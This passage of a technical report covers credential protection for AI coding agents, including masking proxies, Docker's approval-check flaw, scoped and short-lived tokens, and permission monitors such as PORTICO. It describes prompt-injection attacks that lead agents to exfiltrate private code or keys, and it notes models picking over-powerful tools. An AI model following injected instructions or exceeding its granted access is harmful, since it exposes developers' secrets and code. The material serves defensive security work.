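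Masking also doesn't work for programs that ignore the proxy settings. Many JavaScript tools make web requests with the `fetch()` function in Node.js, which ignores these settings by default, although versions from 24 onwards have an option to respect them.

Terminating TLS also lets the proxy read everything that passes through it, including passwords for services unrelated to the masked token. This is acceptable when the proxy runs on the developer's own machine, but it makes the proxy a more valuable target.

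Anthropic describes an alternative that avoids interception. The agent calls a custom tool, such as an MCP server for Git, and the tool passes the command to a service outside the sandbox that adds the login and contacts GitHub. The agent sees only the tool's interface. This takes more work, because someone has to write or choose a tool for each service, but the tool can offer just a few operations, such as pushing one branch.

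### Values with structure and credential files

Some secrets are part of a longer value, such as the connection string in `DATABASE_URL`. A program that parses the string will fail if a random placeholder replaces the whole value. Claude Code can mask only the secret part, using a pattern the developer supplies, and has similar options for tokens that contain encoded data.

This doesn't solve the problem with the laptop's database password. If the password were masked, the test could still read the address, but the proxy can replace a placeholder only in traffic that passes through it, and most database drivers don't use the proxy. Many databases also require the client to prove that it has the password by computing an answer to a challenge. The placeholder then never appears in the traffic, so the proxy can't find and replace it.

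Claude Code treats credential files differently on Linux and macOS. GitHub's command-line tool, for example, can keep its login token in a settings file. On Linux, sandboxed commands read a copy of the file with a placeholder where the token was, and the tool works as usual. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file, so a tool that needs it to log in fails inside the sandbox. A Mac user can put the token in an environment variable and mask the variable instead.

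If the developer gives no pattern for a file, Claude Code replaces the entire contents with one placeholder, which suits a file that holds a single token. Claude Code hides the file completely if it can't mask it safely, such as when the entry names a folder or the file is larger than 8 MiB.

By default, if a pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the entry, and on Linux sandboxed commands can then read the real file. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may not exist yet, such as those in a settings file from before the user has logged in. But a pattern can also miss a credential that is present, because the developer made a mistake or a new version of the tool stores the token in another form. The mask would then stop working, though the settings would still appear to require it. Anthropic advises setting the no-match option to `deny` if this might happen. On macOS, Claude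 Code normally blocks the file before it tries the pattern, so the problem doesn't arise.

### AWS requests need a new signature

Amazon's cloud uses an access key with two parts, an identifier and a secret. A program sends the identifier with each request but uses the secret only to compute a signature. Leaving out the steps that derive the signing key, the calculation is:

signature = HMAC(key derived from the secret, summary of the request)

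HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a message to produce a short code. Amazon does the same calculation with its own copy of the secret and rejects the request if the results differ.

A command that has only placeholder credentials will produce a signature that Amazon rejects. A proxy can't fix the signature by replacing text, because the request doesn't contain the secret. Claude Code's proxy therefore recognises the placeholder identifier, discards the signature and computes a new one with the real credentials.

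This is why the developer has to mask both the identifier and the secret. If only the secret is masked, the request carries the real identifier and a signature made with a placeholder. The proxy cannot detect that the request needs correcting, so Amazon rejects it. Claude Code pairs the usual AWS variables automatically when the developer masks their whole values, and it has a setting for pairing variables that have other names.

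The proxy can't recompute the signature on some kinds of request:

- streaming uploads
- presigned URLs, which are web addresses with a signature inside them
- requests that use a variant of the signature called SigV4A

The proxy blocks any such request signed with a masked key. The developer can have the proxy forward it instead, but the only benefit is seeing Amazon's own error message.

Anthropic describes re-signing for credentials in environment variables, but the laptop's AWS key is in a file. The simplest arrangement would be to hide the file, put the key in environment variables and mask them. Hiding the file is enough for the failing test, which doesn't use AWS.

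### Why a repository can't authorise a substitution

A project can include its own Claude Code settings file. Suppose a stranger's repository could use that file to mask `GITHUB_TOKEN` and name the stranger's server as an approved host. After the developer downloaded the project and started work, a command from the project would send the placeholder to that server. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the real token, and the stranger would receive it.

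Claude Code therefore ignores masking entries in a repository's settings and accepts them only from the developer's own settings, a company's managed settings or an option given at startup. The same restriction applies to TLS termination and the settings for AWS signatures. A repository can still add an entry that denies access to a credential, because this can only reduce what a command can reach.

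If a user starts Claude Code without their personal settings file, the program still applies the file's rules on credential files as restrictions, but it drops the file's masks on environment variables. A sandboxed command would then presumably receive the real `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

### Docker's proxy

Docker Sandboxes runs the agent in a microVM and the credential proxy on the host. As of early December 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* describes two main ways to store a secret for the proxy.

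The first is for known services such as GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic. The proxy writes the login header on HTTPS requests to a fixed list of the service's domains, and inside the sandbox the credential appears only as the text `proxy-managed`. Docker's list for GitHub includes the addresses for code and the API, and also `gist.github.com`, where users publish snippets of text. The proxy doesn't add credentials to unencrypted requests.

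The second, which Docker calls experimental, is for any other secret. The developer names the hosts, and commands get a random placeholder in an environment variable. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* stated that the proxy would replace this placeholder anywhere in a request. By December, Docker had limited the replacement to particular headers. If the proxy also replaced placeholders in request bodies, a command could write one into a comment on a public site, and the proxy would publish the real secret. Anthropic refers more broadly to substitution "inside request contents", which is another reason to keep a credential's list of hosts short.

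A service can also send a secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy searches responses to requests that use custom secrets and hides any copies it finds, including those in common encodings such as base64. Docker warns that this can't catch everything. The proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket connections, which stay open for messages in both directions, or detect a secret split between two fields.

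Docker usually stores the real credentials in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux machine without a keychain, it stores them in a file that any process with the developer's permissions can read. A developer who also runs another agent directly on the laptop would need to hide the file from that agent.

Docker can also fetch a secret from a password manager or another program on the host when the proxy needs it. It tells users to keep these programs, and any settings they load, out of folders the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could edit one of the programs, and Docker would run the altered version on the host with the developer's access.

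In a test of the product published on DZone, a site for software developers, an agent made authenticated requests throughout a session, while a search of its environment found no key. The article reports that all seven of its isolation checks passed. Prasakis compared five microVM products and found that Docker Sandboxes and his own SideKernel had built-in storage for the agent's login, but only Docker could store other secrets. Neither result establishes that the proxy will send the key only to destinations the developer approved.

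### The flaw in Docker's approval check

That second requirement failed in the autumn of 2026. Docker lets developers install kits, which are packaged agent configurations that other people can write. A kit names the services it needs and the domains that should receive each key. The developer approves this once, and Docker saves the approval with the list of domains.

In *CVE-2026-136998*, Peyton Kennedy of the software security company Endor Labs reported that the proxy never checked the saved domains. When a request arrived, the proxy checked only that the developer had approved some use of the service, then used the destination in the current version of the kit. A kit's publisher could get approval for a legitimate destination, release an update with a different one, and receive the developer's real key without another prompt.

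The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that the approval remained valid after the developer deleted the sandbox. A malicious update could add its own server to the network allow list, so the network limit gave no protection. The flaw was hard to notice because Docker's log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. Keys are available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so the stolen key might be one the developer used for everything.

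Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy key and a server on his own machine. He tested one of 13 built-in integrations that share the same code. In his tests, a kit still couldn't pass itself off as one of Docker's built-in agents, and the approval prompt still defaulted to refusal. Nobody had reported an attack by 1 December.

The flaw's severity rating depends on the scoring system. Kennedy rated it 8.2 out of 10, or High, under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. He first gave it 9.3 but lowered the score because the attack arrives in a file that the developer fetches. Under the newer version 4.0, he scores it 6.9 and Docker scores it 5.6, both Medium. Kennedy and Docker disagree about whether to count the harm to the account that the stolen key opens, which is most of the harm for the developer on the laptop.

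Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), confirms that the product recorded the approved destinations but did not enforce them for third-party kits. The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review their existing approvals, and replace their keys if they find anything suspicious. The log can help a little because it would still list a connection to an unfamiliar host.

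Docker also changed its documentation. The earlier version described a saved approval as "only an approval record" and the kit's own rules as the limit on where a key could go. The December version states that the saved list of domains controls where the proxy can send the key.

In this case, the proxy leaked the key because it trusted a file that the attacker could change, even though nothing escaped from the virtual machine and the agent never saw the key. Claude Code avoids the same mistake by not accepting masking rules from a repository. When a proxy holds the secrets, the developer no longer has to worry about programs in the sandbox reading them, but an error in the proxy's approval rules can expose them all. A developer can limit the risk by storing a key for one sandbox only, and by loading kits from a local copy and reading the changes before updating it.

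The proxy's own code can also be attacked. Anthropic lists LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different model providers, among the tools that can add credentials. Vyskočil and colleagues cite a March 2026 supply chain attack on LiteLLM as an attempt to steal the keys agents use to reach their models.

### Terok's vault

Vyskočil and colleagues point out that the key must be hidden from the program that is supposed to use it. Terok's vault does this with a proxy that intercepts the agent's outgoing traffic and inserts the real key. The vault uses the computer's security chip, if there is one, to encrypt its contents, which protects the stored copy if someone steals the disk.

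Besides the vault, Terok has a firewall that would make it hard to send out a model key if one reached the container. The agent pushes only to Terok's copy of the repository, so it doesn't need a GitHub login to finish the task. Terok creates a separate SSH key for the project and uses it outside the container. On the laptop, the agent would therefore work without a GitHub credential, rather than with a disguised one.

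### Limits on methods and paths in Aegis OS

A list of allowed hosts is too coarse a control for a site like GitHub, because an agent can still use a token that the proxy sends only to `api.github.com` to post the project's private code in a public snippet. *Aegis OS* adds finer limits by tying each secret to a host, a type of request and the beginning of a path. In its example, an agent can read from and post to one organisation's repositories and read the user's profile, but the proxy refuses a request to delete an issue or create a snippet. The proxy converts each path to a standard form before checking it, so that a command can't disguise a forbidden path as a permitted one.

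The proxy also scans the address and the first 64 KiB of the body of outgoing requests for placeholders, the real values of stored secrets, private keys and common token formats. If it finds one, it refuses the request.

The Aegis OS design, unlike Terok's, comes with tests of 20 attacks, all of which failed. Ten were attempts to send a token to unauthorised sites or get around the proxy, and the other ten misused approved sites. When its developer turned off the scanner and the limits on each secret, all ten attacks that misused approved sites succeeded.

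These results show that the checks do what their developer intended, but they are much weaker evidence of how the checks would hold up against an attacker who has studied them. *Aegis OS* acknowledges that the same person built the system and wrote the attacks, and designed each group of attacks for a particular component. It also reports that an early version of the benchmark counted a sandbox as compromised when it had only failed to reach its proxy, an error found only when the tests ran on Linux.

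All 20 attacks succeeded against a simulated version of an ordinary coding sandbox with network access. But that version kept the real token in an environment variable, so it doesn't represent Claude Code with masking turned on.

According to the paper, two weaknesses remain. An agent that can post to an issue can include private source code, or a secret encoded in a way the scanner doesn't recognise. Like other credential proxies, Aegis OS also needs a temporary certificate authority to read requests from tools that open their own encrypted connections.

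| Product | What limits where the real secret goes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A list of hosts for each credential | Anthropic's description |
| Docker Sandboxes | Approved domains for each service, enforced for third-party kits since 0.55.0 | DZone's checks of isolation, and Kennedy's test of the flaw |
| Terok | The vault's proxy, with a firewall behind it | A description of the design and the working system |
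| Aegis OS | Host, type of request and path, plus a scan of the content | 20 attacks by its developer, none successful |

### Requests that the token permits

As with an SSH agent, keeping the secret out of the sandbox stops a command from copying it but not from using it. A hostile command on the laptop can send the placeholder to `api.github.com` just as GitHub's own tool does. The proxy will add the real token to a request that deletes a repository, and Claude Code's host list can't distinguish that request from the one that opens the pull request.

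In the attack on Nx, a script published stolen credentials through the victim's own GitHub account. If the script had run in a sandbox with a masked GitHub token, it would have stolen a worthless placeholder instead of that token. But the proxy would still have authenticated the upload, because GitHub was an approved host, and the upload would have included any AWS or SSH key the script could read. A sandbox that masks one secret therefore still needs read rules to hide the others.

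The token also lets the agent read any repository it covers. If it covers ten private repositories, an injected instruction can make the agent fetch code from all ten and post it elsewhere on GitHub. Anthropic warns about this combination of broad credentials and an allowed domain, and advises developers to make sure the agent can't use the domain to send data out.

An attacker who controls the agent still can't take the token out of the proxy, so their access ends with the session. The proxy can also record every authenticated request in one place. During the session, however, a proxy that checks only the host will forward any request the agent makes to an allowed host, so the token's permissions determine how much harm those requests can do.

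## Limiting what a credential permits and how long it lasts

The developer can limit which resources the GitHub token, or any other credential, covers, which actions it permits, how long it lasts, and who can present it.

The service that accepts the credential enforces these limits, so they still apply after a thief has copied the token to another computer. They also apply when an agent misuses a token it was meant to have. Narrowing a credential therefore helps protect both confidentiality and integrity. If `GITHUB_TOKEN` can only read one repository, neither a thief nor an agent that misunderstands its task can use it to read the others or change any of them, for example by adding malicious code.

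Limiting what a credential permits is also the best protection for the database password in the `.env` file, which neither a read rule nor a proxy can keep from the test. The developer can give the test an account on a separate database with invented data, so that a leaked password exposes very little. Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more widely than one that writes to a live system.

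### Choosing repositories and permissions on GitHub

One of GitHub's two kinds of personal access token, the classic token, can't be limited to chosen repositories. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a classic token and its broad `repo` permission. This gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. To summarize one repository's open issues, the assistant needs only two read-only tools, but an injected instruction can make it use any of the others. The paper cites a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

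A fine-grained token covers the repositories of a single user or organisation. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the developer can limit it to particular repositories, choose each permission separately and set an expiry date. For the task on the laptop, the token needs access to only one repository, with write permission for its contents so the agent can push, and for pull requests if the agent opens one. The agent couldn't use this token to delete the repository or read the developer's other private code.

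It could still push to the main branch, because the permission covers all of the repository's contents. The developer needs a separate rule on the repository to make every change go through a pull request. GitHub's template for agents and scripts that update code also includes permission to edit workflow files, which define the automated jobs GitHub runs for the project. GitHub suggests removing that permission if the task doesn't need it.

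Programs can also get tokens through a GitHub App, a registered program with its own identity that a user or organisation installs on chosen repositories. GitHub describes three steps:

1. A program that holds the app's private key signs a short statement of the app's identity.
2. It sends the statement to GitHub with the number of the installation, and can list the repositories and permissions it wants.
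3. GitHub returns an installation token that expires after one hour.

The request can name up to 500 repositories, and it can never get more than the app already has:

token's permissions = app's permissions ∩ requested permissions

If the request lists nothing, however, the token gets everything the installation allows, so a program that uses the default gets a token that is short-lived but broad in scope.

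### Temporary credentials for AWS

The key in the laptop's AWS file may work until someone deletes it. Amazon's Security Token Service (STS) can issue temporary credentials instead. A program asks STS to let it take on a role, which is a set of permissions that an administrator has defined, and can attach a session policy that narrows the role for this one session. STS returns an access key, a secret and a session token that all expire together. The session policy can remove permissions from the role but can't add any:

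session's permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to change a cloud firewall. The session policy permits only adding a rule for incoming traffic on one named group of machines. A broker outside the agent requests the credentials only after checking that the change has been approved and that the approval hasn't been withdrawn. STS sessions last at least 15 minutes, so the agent has the credentials for that long even if it needs them for only ten seconds.

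The same approach works for most of the laptop's secrets, although the details depend on what each service offers.

| Secret | What a copy gives its holder | A narrower replacement |
|---|---|---|
| `GITHUB_TOKEN`, if it is a classic token with broad permissions | Every repository the developer can access | A fine-grained token for one repository |
| SSH private key | Every server and code host that accepts it | A deploy key, which GitHub accepts for one repository only |
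| AWS credentials file | Everything the key permits, until someone deletes it | Temporary credentials with a session policy |
| Database password | Whatever the database account can do | An account on a test database |

### Repository-hours and the first minute

Suppose one token covers 40 repositories for 90 days and another covers one repository for an hour. A simple measure of exposure multiplies the number of repositories by the number of hours:

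40 repositories × 90 days × 24 hours = 86,400 repository-hours

1 repository × 1 hour = 1 repository-hour

The longer lifetime is realistic. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) capped the lifetime of existing npm publishing tokens at 90 days. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* gives a default maximum of 366 days for GitHub's own fine-grained tokens in organisations. Its classic tokens don't have to expire.

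The ratio of 86,400 to one exaggerates the difference if the thief acts quickly. A script can copy 40 ordinary repositories in minutes, so a thief who uses the stolen token at once gets 40 repositories with the first token and one with the second. The difference in lifetime, a factor of 2,160, matters only if time passes between the leak and when the thief uses the token, as it often does. A token can sit in a session transcript or a public test log for weeks before anyone finds it, and a one-hour token is useless by then. A short lifetime therefore protects well against old leaks but poorly against an attacker who is already steering the agent.

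The measure also doesn't account for what the token can do in its first minute. An agent can publish private code or push a malicious change in seconds, and the damage remains after the token expires. A repository of lecture notes counts the same as one with customer records, and reading counts the same as deleting. Parkinson and colleagues propose a related measure, authority-time, that gives more weight to more powerful permissions, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration in their example. The weights don't reflect how sensitive the data is, so Parkinson and colleagues handle that with separate rules. They acknowledge that capping authority-time limits exposure rather than harm, and recommend either requiring approval each time for any action whose misuse can't be undone or forbidding it.

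An expiry date achieves little if the token can be used to create access that lasts longer. Some npm tokens skip two-factor authentication so that automated jobs can use them. Before July 2026, an attacker with such a token could create new tokens or add a maintainer to a package, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Those actions now require a person to complete two-factor authentication. The developer should check whether any short-lived token has similar permissions, such as permission to add SSH keys to an account.

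### Passing on a narrower credential

Often a program has a broad token, but an agent needs only a narrower one. OAuth, the framework behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, has a standard for obtaining one called token exchange (RFC 8693). The program sends its token to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and specifies the service and permissions needed. If the server's policy allows the exchange, the server returns a new token. This token can identify both the user and the agent acting for the user, so that a log can show which agent made a request.

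The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the original, so whether it is depends on the server's policy. The exchange also has to happen outside the sandbox. If the agent holds the original token, an injected instruction can make the agent use that one instead.

Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a credential without contacting the server. The service creates a macaroon by applying HMAC, the function Amazon uses to sign requests, to an identifier and a secret key that only the service has. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction by applying HMAC again, with the previous signature as the key:

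signature 0 = HMAC(service's secret key, identifier)

signature 1 = HMAC(signature 0, "only this repository")

signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "expires at 15:00")

The holder passes on the identifier, the list of restrictions and the last signature. The service starts from its secret key, recomputes the chain, and checks that every restriction holds. An agent that receives signature 2 can add more restrictions before it hands the macaroon to another agent. But it can't remove the expiry time, because it would need signature 1, and HMAC can't be reversed to find it.

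Credentials that a holder can narrow but not broaden suit agents that divide work among several sub-agents, since each can receive less access than the one above it. Parkinson and colleagues see such credentials as one basis for controlling these chains. The drawback is that the service has to accept them. A program that holds a GitHub token, for example, can't make a narrower version of it without going through GitHub.

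### Tying a token to its holder

Under most of these limits, anyone who has a copy of a token can still use it. DPoP (RFC 9449) is a standard that also limits who can present a web token, by tying it to a key pair. The program creates the key pair and proves that it has the private key when it requests the token. The server records a fingerprint of the public key in the token or alongside it. With each later request, the program signs a new proof that covers the request's method and address, the current time and a hash of the token. The service checks that the key that signed the proof matches the fingerprint, and rejects a proof that is too old or belongs to a different request.

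A thief who copies only the token can't produce these proofs. The private key needs the same protection as an SSH key and has the same weakness, because a hostile command on the laptop can still use the token if it can get signatures from the key. Under GitHub's instructions, programs send installation tokens as ordinary bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

DPoP stops a thief from using the developer's token elsewhere. An attacker could also bring their own key into Claude Cowork's virtual machine, where a proxy stops them from using it. An agent that handles private files may need both protections, because either credential can be used to send data out.

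### How agent products limit credentials

Codex's cloud version, which runs tasks in containers that OpenAI manages, limits access to secrets by stage of work instead of by time. According to OpenAI, the container can use the network during setup to install what the project needs, and the secrets the user has configured are available. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent phase, which runs offline unless the user turns on internet access. This design suits a token for a private package registry, because the project needs the token once, before the model has read anything hostile.

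The method doesn't work for the laptop's database password, because the test needs it while the agent is working. And if the setup script writes a token into a settings file, removing the original secret presumably leaves that copy behind.

In the local version of Cowork, the virtual machine's session token has fewer permissions than the user's login. Anthropic can revoke the token separately, so if a session goes wrong, the user doesn't have to log in again everywhere else. Anthropic says it is still working out whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and expects the answer to be a mix of the two.

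Terok's git gateway gives the agent its own copy of the repository, where it can commit, branch, merge and push freely. The user decides which changes to forward to the real repository. The user also decides when to update the copy, and the agent can't read branches that haven't been copied. This is a much narrower permission than "write to contents", because even a hijacked agent can't put code on GitHub directly.

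The gateway relies on the user to find anything harmful before it is forwarded. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this check is a burden and isn't trivial, especially if the agent is hiding something, though the user can review the combined result instead of every small commit. Vyskočil and colleagues also plan to let the gateway pass pull requests and issues in both directions, which would be more convenient but would expose the agent to text written by strangers.

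The npm registry now offers a similar arrangement as a permission. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes how a project can limit its automated publishing to "stage-only", which lets the automated job upload a new version but requires a maintainer to approve its release. From January 2027, GitHub aims to apply a comparable limit to npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication. An attacker who stole such a token could still read private packages with it, but would need a maintainer's approval to publish malware.

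### Access that ends with each step

Even a token limited to one task may permit more than the agent needs at a given moment. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies permissions that stay available after the step that justified them has ended. Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a monitor that sits between the model and its tools and works from a written contract for each task.

In one example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another, `serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it asks for `serialization.py`, PORTICO checks that the contract allows this and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and certain actions. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and rejects any attempt to reuse it. PORTICO runs the tests itself, so a model can't change its permissions by claiming that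 they passed.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them.

| Test | PORTICO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading a file after the step ended | 0 of 10 allowed | 10 of 10 allowed, without withdrawal |
| Writing through an old handle | 0 of 6 carried out | 6 of 6 carried out, without withdrawal |
| Completed runs in the main coding tests | 161 of 185 | 180 of 185, with a fixed allow list |
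| Further tests on real Python projects | 31 of 42 succeeded | 42 of 42 succeeded, without withdrawal |

The first two rows show that the mechanism works as designed. They don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed, and Santos-Grueiro describes the write test as a check that the system follows its own protocol. The last two rows better show how the limits interfere with the agent's tasks. Some tasks failed because a permission ended too early or the model didn't ask for it again. With only the starting permissions and no way to request more, the agent succeeded in only 21% of the main coding runs, so agents need some way to expand their access.

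PORTICO controls only tool calls that pass through it. Someone also has to write each contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. Withdrawing access protects integrity better than confidentiality. An agent that has lost access to a file can't change it, but whatever it has already read is still in its context and may have reached the model's provider.

### When a task's needs are unknown in advance

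When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the cause may be in another private repository that nobody thought to include in the agent's token. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the task. Organisations usually give people access by role because nobody could reissue it for every job, whereas an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read. The paper adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes.

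That is true of the credentials it doesn't receive, but the program still has to choose correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it can be unclear how to divide a task into permissions, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. It also argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused requests and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

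Leaving the choice of tool to the model is risky too. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 models across 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the models chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

One proposal gives the agent a small amount of permanent access and a budget for temporary additions. Each addition has a time limit and uses up the budget faster if it is more powerful or if the agent keeps asking. When the budget runs out, all the additions end and the owner has to approve more. Separate rules forbid dangerous combinations regardless of the budget. One rule prevents a session from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to write publicly, a combination that is essentially Willison's trifecta.

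In the simulation, an injected instruction makes the agent request one private repository per minute. It gets eight before the budget stops it, and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes. The total is just under two repository-hours, which is tiny by that measure but long enough to read all eight. The rule against the dangerous combination, not the budget, stopped the agent from publishing what it had read. The rule still applied after the agent lost access to the repositories, because the private text was still in its context. It would also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner made an exception. The simulation's parameters were chosen to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet tested whether real models would respond sensibly to such a budget.

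### Services that can't express the limit

A developer can choose only from the permissions a service offers. According to GitHub's documentation, fine-grained tokens can't be used to contribute to a public repository where the user isn't a member, to work as an outside collaborator, or to access several organisations at once. They also don't work with GitHub's package registry. A developer who wants an agent to help with someone else's open-source project may therefore have to use a classic token. GitHub says it is working to close these gaps.

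Some limits are also weaker than they look. If an organisation sets a maximum token lifetime, GitHub blocks members' longer-lived tokens from the organisation's resources but doesn't revoke them, so a stolen token would still work on the member's personal repositories.

Jha and colleagues list enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the open research problems for coding agents. If a service doesn't offer a suitable permission, a proxy can limit the agent by checking the method and path of each request, as Aegis OS does. The limit applies only to requests that go through the proxy, so a thief who gets the token itself can bypass it.

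### The secret that issues the others

To get a short-lived token, a program must prove that it is entitled to one, usually with a longer-lived secret. For a GitHub App, this secret is the app's private key, which GitHub says doesn't expire and calls the single most valuable secret an app has. If the developer switches to one-hour tokens but leaves the app's key in a readable file, an agent or a thief can copy it and create new tokens until someone revokes the key. The laptop would then be less secure than with a single fine-grained token that expired after a week. A long-lived AWS key that can request temporary credentials creates the same problem.

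GitHub recommends storing a GitHub App's private key in a vault that will sign with it but never release it. Putting the key in an environment variable is weaker, because an attacker who reads the variable can act as the app indefinitely. Wilcox (2026), whose employer runs GitHub Apps at large scale, reports that many teams still load the raw key into their running programs.

As with `ssh-agent`, a command that can ask the vault for signatures can still obtain tokens. The program that requests tokens should therefore run outside the sandbox and set each token's repositories and permissions itself, rather than accept them from the agent. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends a different credential for each run. If several agents share one administrator's token, nobody can tell from the logs which agent made a change.

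The service can also issue tokens itself. *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* reports that GitHub's agent workflows no longer need a personal access token from the user. This change helps with agents that run on GitHub, but not with agents on a laptop.

Running a signing service is a lot of work for a single developer making one push. The developer can instead create a fine-grained token that covers one repository and expires in a few days, and have a proxy hold it. This requires no master key. The developer has to create a new token by hand each time the old one expires, however, and may be tempted to choose a longer lifetime. GitHub still allows tokens that never expire.
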